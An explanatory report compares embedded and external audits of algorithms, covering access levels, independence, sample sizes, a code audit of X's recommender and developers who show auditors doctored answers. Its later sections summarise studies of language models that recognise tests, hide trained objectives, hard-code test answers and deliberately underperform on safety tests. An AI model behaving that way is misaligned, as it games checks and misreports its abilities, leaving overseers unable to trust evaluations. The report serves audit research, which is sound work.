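# Embedded and External Algorithmic Audits: What Each Can See and What Each Can Correct

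## What is an embedded audit, and what is an external one?

An algorithmic audit is a structured check of an automated system's behaviour against a stated standard, and it produces findings. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a search engine, a face-recognition service or a large AI model. The developer is the organisation that builds or runs the system and can change it. In an external audit, outsiders examine a system that is already in use, without the developer's cooperation. In an embedded audit, the auditors work inside the developer's organisation or with its cooperation, and use access that the public lacks.

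External audits grew out of field experiments in which researchers sent matched pairs of people or letters to landlords and employers and recorded the responses. Embedded audits borrow from the inspection routines of aviation, medical devices and finance. Both have an obvious weakness. External auditors mostly see a system's outputs and have to infer the rest, while embedded auditors either work for the developer or, in most cases, need its permission to be there.

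### The parts of an audit

Published definitions of an audit share a core but differ in strictness. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) starts from a software standard of the engineering body IEEE, which defines an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" with such things as regulations, plans and specifications. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that the evaluation should be systematic and based on evidence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) is stricter and requires criteria that an auditor can verify without ambiguity. It also requires a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, whereas a risk assessment may end in an open-ended list of concerns.

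An audit needs a system, a standard, some evidence, a finding and a recipient. Suppose a software company sells employers a program that scores job applicants from an online questionnaire and sends the top scorers to interview. The system is the program together with its cut-off score. The standard could be the four-fifths rule from the US guidelines on employee selection, under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women pass, those counts are the evidence. The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's, so the finding is that the program falls short of the rule. The recipient might be the software company, an employer, a regulator or the public. Who receives the finding affects what can be corrected, because an employer can stop using the program but only the software company can rebuild it.

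The 20-percentage-point gap between the two pass rates is a disparity, a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups of people. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the standard. If the standard only forbids the program to use an applicant's sex as an input, the program may pass the audit despite the gap.

To explain the disparity, an auditor has to ask what the program predicts. No database records whether an applicant will do the job well, so the engineers train the program to predict a stand-in, called the target label, such as the ratings that managers gave to current staff. If managers gave lower ratings to people who had taken long leave, and most of those people were women, a program that predicts the ratings accurately will carry that pattern over to new applicants.

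### Three kinds of access

Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and see outputs. An auditor with this access to the hiring program could fill in the questionnaire many times, changing one answer at a time, and might discover that a two-year career gap lowers the score sharply. That finding would be useful, but it wouldn't explain why the program penalises the gap.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect the system's internals, such as its code, its internal activity and its weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). The auditor could now confirm that sex is not an input and see how heavily career gaps count. This may take an afternoon with a simple model. With a complicated one, reading the code may reveal very little about what the model does, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues warned in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). They gave the example of the discussion site Reddit,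 which had published most of its ranking code, yet expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. They also pointed out that harmful behaviour may come from combining an algorithm with a particular dataset, in which case the code alone will not reveal it.

Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documents, logs and staff around the system. In the hiring example, it would let the auditor find the managers' ratings and ask the person who chose them whether anyone had checked how managers rated people returning from leave. The fault lies in the choice of target label, which an auditor could suspect from the outputs alone but could hardly establish.

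Audits also differ in how much auditors must trust the developer, and auditors often have to take its word that what they see is complete. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies with the most capable models. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, and could rule out material deception by it at the highest. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and think the upper two are not yet feasible.

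### Four arrangements

Uninvited outsiders, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups, carry out external audits. Invited outsiders carry out cooperative audits under an agreement with the developer. An appointed monitor is an outsider who gets inside access under a settlement, a court order or a regulation, whether or not the developer welcomes it. The developer's own employees carry out internal audits.

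Cooperative audits, internal audits and the work of appointed monitors are all embedded. Embedded evaluators are the newest kind of invited outsider. They belong to an outside organisation but work inside an AI company, with access close to that of its staff.

The table gives the typical terms, including the redaction right, which is a developer's contractual power to remove material from an auditor's report before publication.

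| Arrangement | What the auditors see | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who can change the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvited outsiders | Outputs, public documents, users' experiences | The auditors or their funders | The auditors | The developer, which need not reply |
| Invited outsiders | Whatever the agreement grants, often including code, data or staff | Often the developer | The contract decides; the developer may hold a redaction right | The developer, which usually hears the findings first |
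| Appointed monitor | Whatever the order, settlement or rule compels | The developer or the public, depending on the scheme | The terms of appointment decide | The developer, sometimes under an obligation to act |
| The developer's employees | Potentially everything | The developer | The developer | The developer, through colleagues of the auditors |

In all of these arrangements, only the developer can change the system, but they differ in how directly and how early findings reach the developer. Raji and colleagues (2020) argue that internal auditors can work with the product team before launch and can inform a decision to abandon a product. External audits tend to come after deployment, when the system has already affected people.

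The terms on which appointed monitors work vary most. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveys audit schemes in finance, health, environmental protection and other fields outside AI. Public agencies inspect nursing homes, for example, while private parties audit children's toys. Whether the auditor is public or private typically determines whether the audited business pays for the audit. Every scheme gave auditors some way to reach confidential information, such as entering premises or reading financial records. Outside auditors of AI products have often had no such access.

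### Access and independence

Access and independence can vary separately, so the audits in the table don't fall on a single scale from distant and impartial to close and compromised. Raji and colleagues treat the two as separate design features in *Outsider Oversight*, and Brundage and colleagues make each its own principle. AI companies have begun to draw the same distinction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It also named independence as a requirement, which means, for example, that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

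A journalist who tests a hiring program with invented applicants has plenty of independence but hardly any access. An employee on an internal audit team has plenty of access but hardly any independence. A consultant has little of either if they receive a prepared extract of the data and the client decides whether anyone else reads the report. In some industries, auditors routinely have much of both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites US laws that provide for onsite inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

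People disagree about whether an auditor paid by the organisation it audits can be independent. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the audited organisation, or if the organisation pays for the audit but rigorous safeguards protect against conflicts of interest. Financial auditing works on the second basis. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues class anyone with a direct employment or contractual tie to the organisation as internal. The main question is whether safeguards can offset a paying client's influence, and it is at least partly empirical.

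### Where the terms come from

Sandvig and colleagues date the audit study to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed it to detect racial discrimination in housing. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it back to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers jointly surveyed discrimination in their own communities. Civil rights had no statutory protection yet, so these groups relied on persuasion. Some met with the businesses they had audited to go over the results, a form of cooperation that predates algorithmic audits.

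Two testers in an in-person audit always differ in more ways than the one under study, so researchers moved towards letters and résumés, where they could control every detail. In one well-known experiment, which Vecchione and colleagues describe, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four varied résumés. Otherwise equal applicants heard back markedly less often when the résumé signalled that they were Black.

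Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar audits of internet platforms. Their opening case was SABRE, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. It also listed other carriers' flights, and American's staff tuned the ranking to favour American's. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

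Without such a rule, researchers would have to find their own ways to study an algorithm. Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs: reading the code where it is available, collecting information from ordinary users, sending automated queries, running programs that pose as users, and recruiting human testers. Earlier housing studies had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much. Sandvig and colleagues expected that an algorithm audit would usually target one powerful company, and that the company would fight back. As in the older studies, the audited party was not supposed to know about the test.

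In 2020, Raji and colleagues proposed a framework for internal audits called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. One of their examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles it must meet, and they assess its likely social impact. They do little work on the system itself. In the mapping stage, they work out who built which part, interview those people, and start a list of foreseeable failures, a technique from safety engineering. For the photo booth, the list would include failing on people who smile differently, such as some autistic people. In the artifact collection stage, the auditors gather the documents that should have been produced during development, including a description of the training data and a "model card"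 on the model's intended uses and performance. If documents are missing, the auditors may require the product team to write them. In the photo booth example, the documents show that more than three quarters of the faces in the dataset belong to people aged 45 or younger.

In the fourth stage, testing, the auditors try to provoke the failures on their list and rank each risk by likelihood and severity. They find that the photo booth works worse for some groups. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the original principles and agree on a repair plan with the engineers, which might include retraining on more varied faces and making the automatic trigger optional. Raji and colleagues also apply the same stages to a tool for screening child-abuse reports, and suggest that reflection might lead to cancelling that project. Both cases are hypothetical, so the paper offers no evidence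 of how companies respond to the procedure. The paper acknowledges that the main danger is that an internal audit may turn into reputation management.

A year later, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues found that their own audit fitted neither tradition (*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, 2021). They were university researchers, but they had privileged access to the source code of pymetrics, a startup that screens job candidates, and worked under a published contract with the company. They introduced the term "cooperative audit" for this arrangement.

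The term "embedded assessment" dates from 2026. Charnock and colleagues use it for arrangements in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to an AI company's internal systems, staff and documents, typically in the company's own offices. Earlier outside evaluations mostly tested models through an external interface. That method is well suited to finding out what a model will do when a customer uses it, but poorly suited to finding out how the company supervises the models it uses for its own research, which Charnock and colleagues think increasingly needs independent scrutiny. The scope of the audit has therefore widened from the system to include the organisation around it.

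### The same words for different things

None of these terms has a standard meaning. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* uses "internal" for audits in which independent auditors collaborate with the developer, which is close to what Wilson and colleagues mean by "cooperative". Verma and colleagues use "internal" only for an organisation's own audit team.

The term "third-party" is used for audits with opposite levels of access. Eticas Foundation uses it for audits with restricted access, in which outsiders work without the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues use it for verification that depends on deep access to non-public information.

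Researchers disagree about whether uninvited outsiders carry out audits at all. Vecchione and colleagues observe that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, whereas in social science an audit study is a field experiment on discrimination. Lam and colleagues would exclude outside investigations that lack adequate access, and cite *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, in support. But Raji and colleagues use the phrase "Gender Shades audit" in that paper for an outside test of commercial face-analysis products, and Lam and colleagues concede that the literature widely treats journalists' investigations as exemplary audits. Excluding such investigations would leave out much of the work that made algorithmic auditing known.

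The meaning of "embedded" is already broadening in the same way. Charnock and colleagues require parity with employees who do similar risk assessments. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for "embedded" assessments with four outside organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but objected to the label, arguing that they fell short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised two months earlier.

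## What can outsiders learn about a deployed system?

An outside auditor can use a system, watch other people use it, or read what the developer has published. Most auditors use the system themselves. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms. In 87 of them, researchers collected results automatically without imitating any particular kind of user. In 48 they imitated users with specific traits, and in 32 they relied on a crowd of recruited people. In ten they used a platform's own advertising tools for research, as audits of Meta's advertising have done, and in only one did they read source code.

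### Scraping, test accounts and data from users

In a scraping audit, a program sends many queries and saves the answers. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) cites a study that sent the same 62 search terms to several search engines and compared how varied the sources were. Scraping can show what a system returned for those queries at that time, but little about why, because the researchers don't randomise or manipulate anything. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 earlier audits, calls the method useful mainly for description.

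Test accounts, often called sock puppets, give better evidence of what causes differences in treatment. The auditor creates accounts that differ in one trait, such as stated age, makes them behave identically, and compares what they receive. If the difference is larger than chance would produce, the trait is responsible, because nothing else varied. Vecchione and colleagues liken this to older experiments with letters and résumés. But a test account only does what the researcher thought of. To overcome the shortcomings of test accounts, *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) proposes observing how a system reacts to real users' inputs.

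Volunteers can show auditors what a system actually gave them by installing a browser extension or handing over their records. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) cites an audit that combined a survey with a browser extension to look for partisan slant in Google's search results. But volunteers select themselves and differ from one another in many ways at once, so the auditor can mostly just describe what they received, without isolating the cause.

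### How many test profiles does it take?

Suppose the hiring program from the earlier example shortlists 10% of men and 8% of women. An auditor who doesn't know these rates submits invented applications and compares the results. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if no gap exists. The usual approximation for the number of profiles per group is

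$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shortlisting rates, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for the 5% level, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power. The result is 7.85 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 profiles per group. Detecting a gap of 50% against 30% would take only about 90 per group. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a one-point difference (10% against 9%) would take about 13,500 per group.

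Even 3,200 profiles per group may not settle whether the program meets the four-fifths rule. Eight percent is exactly four fifths of 10%, so the program is right at the rule's threshold. If the audit found exactly these rates, the 95% confidence interval for their ratio would run from about 0.68 to 0.94. The auditor could be fairly sure that a gap exists but not whether it is large enough to violate the rule.

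Matched pairs can require a much smaller sample. The auditor submits each application twice, changing only the name. About 400 pairs would detect the same two-point gap if the program always treats identical applications identically and a woman's name never helps. But this design measures only the effect of the name. If women lose out because the program penalises career breaks, and both applications in a pair contain the same break, the auditor will find no gap. Detecting that effect requires profiles that reflect the careers men and women actually have, and therefore the larger sample.

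Neither design shows how the program produces the gap. Either a badly chosen target label or an input that stands in for sex could lead to the same 10% and 8%.

### Reading released code: the case of X

Outsiders might find the explanation in a system's code, if they could get it. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of the code the social network X has released for its recommender system, which chooses the posts in users' "For You" timelines. To show how rare such work is, they cite the review of 176 audits, which included only one code audit, of open-source mobile news apps. Urman and colleagues say code audits are rare because platforms keep their code closed.

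X's release runs to roughly 615,000 lines, too many to read in full. Bekavac and Mayer first used X's public statements to list the components worth inspecting. They then started from the code that assembles the timeline and traced each decision back to the components and data behind it, checking at each step that the current product could reach the code. They stopped when they found the source of a signal or when the next step was not in the release. They gave each component one of four grades.

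| Grade | What an auditor can establish | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | What the component does, with its actual settings | A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III: interface only | That a decision happens and which signals it yields | Labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts |
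| IV: opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" content |

They illustrate the grades with a reply from a user with a blue checkmark, scored for someone who doesn't follow that user. Outsiders can see the 48-hour rule. An external model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and replies, and the code computes a weighted sum of the predictions. All 30 weights in the release default to zero, so X must set the real ones elsewhere. Two further factors cut the score to about 56% of that sum, if X uses their default values.

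Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points on the path that serves posts to users where the code depends on something missing from the release. The missing pieces include the ranking models, the real weights, the definitions of Grok's labels and the criteria for evergreen content. Without them, Bekavac and Mayer couldn't tell how much the checkmark counts in ranking, how Grok's classifications affect moderation, or which kinds of engagement X rewards. Code from 2023 multiplied the scores of authors with the checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run, but checkmark status still goes into a ranking model that outsiders can't inspect.

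The audit established that Grok can label posts as left, right or neutral, and that nothing in the release uses that label for ranking, although X can log how many posts of each kind it served to a viewer. The reachability check also ruled out 36 references to missing parameters that would otherwise have looked like further gaps, because they were in old code that the current product never runs.

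All these findings concern the released code, and outsiders can't confirm that X runs it. X's owner said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository has received two substantive updates since its first release that year. The audit may be most useful for its list of missing pieces, which researchers could request under the EU's data-access rules.

### Answering auditors differently

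Black-box auditors assume that they get the same answers as everyone else, but a developer that recognises their queries can change what they see. Carrier Management (2025) carried a Reuters investigation of how Meta responded when Japanese regulators searched its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements, for scams. According to internal documents, Meta staff identified the search terms people in Japan were using, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found. Meta replied that it also removed these advertisements from its platforms, and that fewer scams in the library therefore meant fewer scams overall. The deletions may well have helped users, but they also meant that the regulators' searches no longer gave a fair picture of the advertisements nobody had searched for.

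Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair system look fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) applied the term to misleading explanations, and showed that a developer could search for simple rules that imitate a model's decisions while appearing fair. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies platforms that change their answers to a regulator but not to other users. This is easier when regulators have to announce an audit in advance.

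A developer can hide a gap between two groups from an audit by changing very few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the minimum number of changes is the part of the gap to be hidden multiplied by the size of the smaller group. In an audit of 400 people split evenly, a developer can hide one percentage point of the gap by changing two answers. In the hiring example, a developer that recognised the 6,400 test profiles could erase the gap by shortlisting 64 more women, or make it statistically insignificant by shortlisting about 20 more women instead of 64.

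It is unclear how often developers do this. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point to inconsistent data that Meta gave researchers, and to differences between Facebook's algorithm before and during a study of polarisation. Faults or ordinary updates could also explain such cases, although the auditors' results would be less reliable either way.

One proposed defence is for auditors to collect their own examples with known correct answers and flag a platform whose answers differ too much from the correct ones. The examples have to stay secret, because a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove.

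Outsiders can also compare the answers a platform gives auditors with those it gives users. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, simulated a platform that showed auditors a doctored version of a biased income-prediction model. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, their test detected the deception 70% of the time, even though they had to guess people's gender from first names. The method fails if the platform can also recognise the auditor on its public site.

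Godinot and colleagues instead propose that the developer answer a large set of queries, and that the auditor use a cryptographic technique to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. A developer that wants to cheat must then falsify many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. Other cryptographic schemes can prove properties of a model without exposing it, but they typically need the developer's active cooperation and may require a lot of computing. Secure hardware requires trust in its manufacturer.

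*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) is more pessimistic about black-box audits, concluding that a platform with a sufficiently flexible model can always game one without losing much accuracy. It recommends giving regulators more access. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), auditors with both the code and the training data would notice if a developer had edited a model's parameters by hand. But they could still miss that a developer had trained many models and presented the most flattering one, because retraining from the same code and data would reproduce that model. The paper suggests that developers register their plans for choosing a model in advance.

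### Language models that recognise tests

An audit of a language model can go wrong even without deception by the developer, because the model may detect that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. Each model's score was roughly the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models from each of three leading companies did better than older ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no ability to recognize tests to nearly the US level within months.

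Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise a test. Recognising a test doesn't have to change behaviour, but there is some evidence that it does. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-research test and decrypted its answers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The previous version took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The author calls the result very tentative, and the experiment tested only one changed line in one environment.

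Outsiders also have trouble measuring evaluation awareness. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic obtained the figure by examining the model's internal activity, which black-box auditors can't do. cheema objects that the company gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment because a model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

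### Accounts, contracts and courts

Outsiders may also face legal trouble, because scraping and test accounts often breach a platform's terms of service. Le Merrer and colleagues analysed French and European law and concluded that auditors risk prosecution, whatever they find, unless the law or the platform gives them a right to audit.

Le Merrer and colleagues also describe a trade-off between strong evidence and privacy. If a flight-booking site promises to list the cheapest flights first, one counterexample proves a breach. Getting evidence that strong about a system such as a job-matching service may require real people's résumés, and a judge could reject results based on résumés the auditor had no right to use. An auditor can avoid the privacy problem by inventing inputs and using the system's answers to build an imitation of it. The researchers think findings about an imitation are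 better suited to whistleblowing, because they carry less weight in court.

A platform can also block researchers' access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers behind New York University's Ad Observatory, who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. Facebook cited users' privacy and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement didn't rule out exceptions for good-faith research.

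US courts have offered researchers some protection. In a 2020 case brought by Sandvig and other researchers, a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still bring civil claims. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over research that involved scraping. A judge dismissed the suit the next year, and X appealed.

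Proposals to better protect outside researchers have made uneven progress. US senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023 to open platforms to independent research, but neither bill became law. In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre asked AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people doing good-faith safety research. The EU has gone further by giving vetted researchers a right to some platform data, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over researchers' access to its data. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer still listed legal constraints among the limits of black-box methods.

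### What outsiders gain by not asking

Outsiders can ask questions without anyone's approval, and they see the same product that users see. Shen and colleagues describe how Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before using it. Users posted test images, built on one another's results and argued about what the results meant, and they found a problem that the company had missed in its own tests.

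Shen and colleagues also cite a product team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after launch that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Users brought backgrounds and purposes that the team hadn't anticipated. Auditors who pose as ordinary users also have some protection against manipulation, since a developer can't easily prepare special answers for someone it takes for a customer.

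Academic auditors are free to choose what they study, but their choices have been rather narrow. Of the 176 audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed, 100 covered the United States, 67 examined Google Search, and 132 focused explicitly on English. None focused explicitly on Hindi, which has some 600 million speakers.

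## Does deeper access change what auditors find?

Black-box auditors can prove that a system fails by finding one input that makes it fail, but they can't prove that it never fails, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue from this and related problems in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more than queries. For example, black-box auditors can't test a chatbot's safety filter separately from the model behind it. If they ask a language model to explain an answer, the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached it. When they find a fault, they learn little about how to repair it.

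### What each kind of access allows

Even partial access to a model's internals, which Casper and colleagues call grey-box access, can help. For example, an auditor who can see the probability the model gave to each possible next word could use those numbers to search for harmful answers more efficiently.

With full white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to build inputs that make the model fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, so a person would probably never think to try them. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Developers often try to train harmful abilities out of a model, and fine-tuning can show whether an ability is gone or only dormant.

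Internal activity may also support conclusions about what a model won't do. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can only compare answers and look for signs of pandering. A white-box auditor could check whether a classifier can distinguish users who reveal that they are conservative from those who reveal that they are liberal, based on the model's internal activity. If it couldn't, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a collection of harmless answers.

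Outside-the-box access helps auditors find out where a fault came from, what the developer has already tested and how people will use the system. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Auditors who can read the developer's test results can focus on what those tests left out.

Most of this work surveys techniques. It shows that more access allows more kinds of test, but auditors with more tests don't necessarily find more faults. To check whether they do, researchers need systems whose faults they already know.

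### Four teams and a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The fault they planted involved reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. Reward models have biases, so they sometimes give high scores to answers that people wouldn't want. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit such biases and not to reveal that it was doing so.

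Four teams then investigated the model. Their methods included testing its behaviour, analysing its training data and using interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective and that the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

This result fits the argument for deeper access, but it doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because the losing team lacked both the training data and the model's internals. According to Google DeepMind, success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The teams may also have differed in skill, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of skill from that of access. Marks and colleagues also couldn't rerun the game with the same people, who now knew the answer.

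AI agents can replay a game many times because each run starts with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, researchers gave the same game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in only 13% of runs, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to winning. But the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so these figures may overstate its ability.

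Training data also mattered for a different planted fault, a model's hidden loyalty to a politician. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that query-only audits missed the loyalty when auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, and often missed it even when they did. A check of the training data flagged examples that had instilled the loyalty.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

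AuditBench is a much larger test, and its results are less favourable to white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in four different ways, which gave them 56 models to audit. They also trained the models not to confess. The behaviours include flattering every user, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

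An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. Each used a helper model to write varied prompts and made the audited model respond in an unusual way. One had it continue raw text, another had it write the user's next message instead of its own, and the third chose the opening words of its reply.

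The white-box tools sometimes beat plain chat, but even their best results were worse than this. Those results came on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two forms of training against confessing. On those models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered it by almost four percentage points where that training was stronger.

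Results varied a lot between behaviours. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features raised this to eight, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. None of the white-box tools exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up that clue successfully in almost every run.

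The agent also failed to follow up on some good evidence. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code. An interpretability tool pointed clearly to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may depend less on how well their tools are packaged.

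AuditBench is still good evidence that an auditor can learn a great deal from outputs. It is weaker evidence of what the public can learn, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let users set the opening words of a reply or make the model write the user's next message. An outsider with only the public product would be closer to the 35.5%. None of the tools gave the agent the training data, so AuditBench doesn't test the value of outside-the-box access.

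### Numerical models and tests for bias

Queries can be even more effective when a system takes a short list of inputs and returns a number. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or dependency after a stroke. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies understated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some treated a known risk factor as protective, and some made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in all but one of those.

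It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had chosen in advance. Most of the failures described something real but small, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The prompt had made the task easier by naming the three kinds of flaw. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for those kinds found all 24.

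Access to the weights added little. GPT-6 Astra's description of a network accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the network's predictions when it had the weights, and 94.7% when it had only queries. But Liu and Yang tested this on only two networks, neither with a planted flaw, so the comparison doesn't show whether weights help an auditor find flaws. In their earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026), AI auditors with a calculation tool also audited simulated networks just as well without seeing the weights. The largest of those networks had 38,401 weights, whereas Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion, so the result may not apply to language models.

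*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) gives some evidence that white-box access helps auditors find bias in language models. It tested for bias by intervening on a model's internal activity instead of rewording its input, and often found substantial bias where an ordinary input-output test had shown little. A different black-box test then supported the finding, which suggests that auditors could have found the bias from outputs alone with a better test.

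### Models that hide what they can do

A model that deliberately underperforms on safety tests could look less dangerous than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a project led from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The auditors, a team of three or four people, had the weights from the start. In the first phase they could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, simple detectors that work on a model's internal activity. After 160 person-hours they had judged only one of the five models correctly. They cleared one of the two underperforming models and suspected all three models that did not underperform.

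In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. They got two of the five right, which is still worse than guessing. This was partly because they didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, though the probes would have led to somewhat better judgements. They also ran out of time to fine-tune every model on every test. Afterwards, the researchers found that fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models.

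Fine-tuning sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This matters more to an auditor checking whether a model is deceptive than to one measuring only how capable it is. Taylor and colleagues used one team of auditors and ten models, including five in a practice game, and don't claim to have measured how often such audits would succeed.

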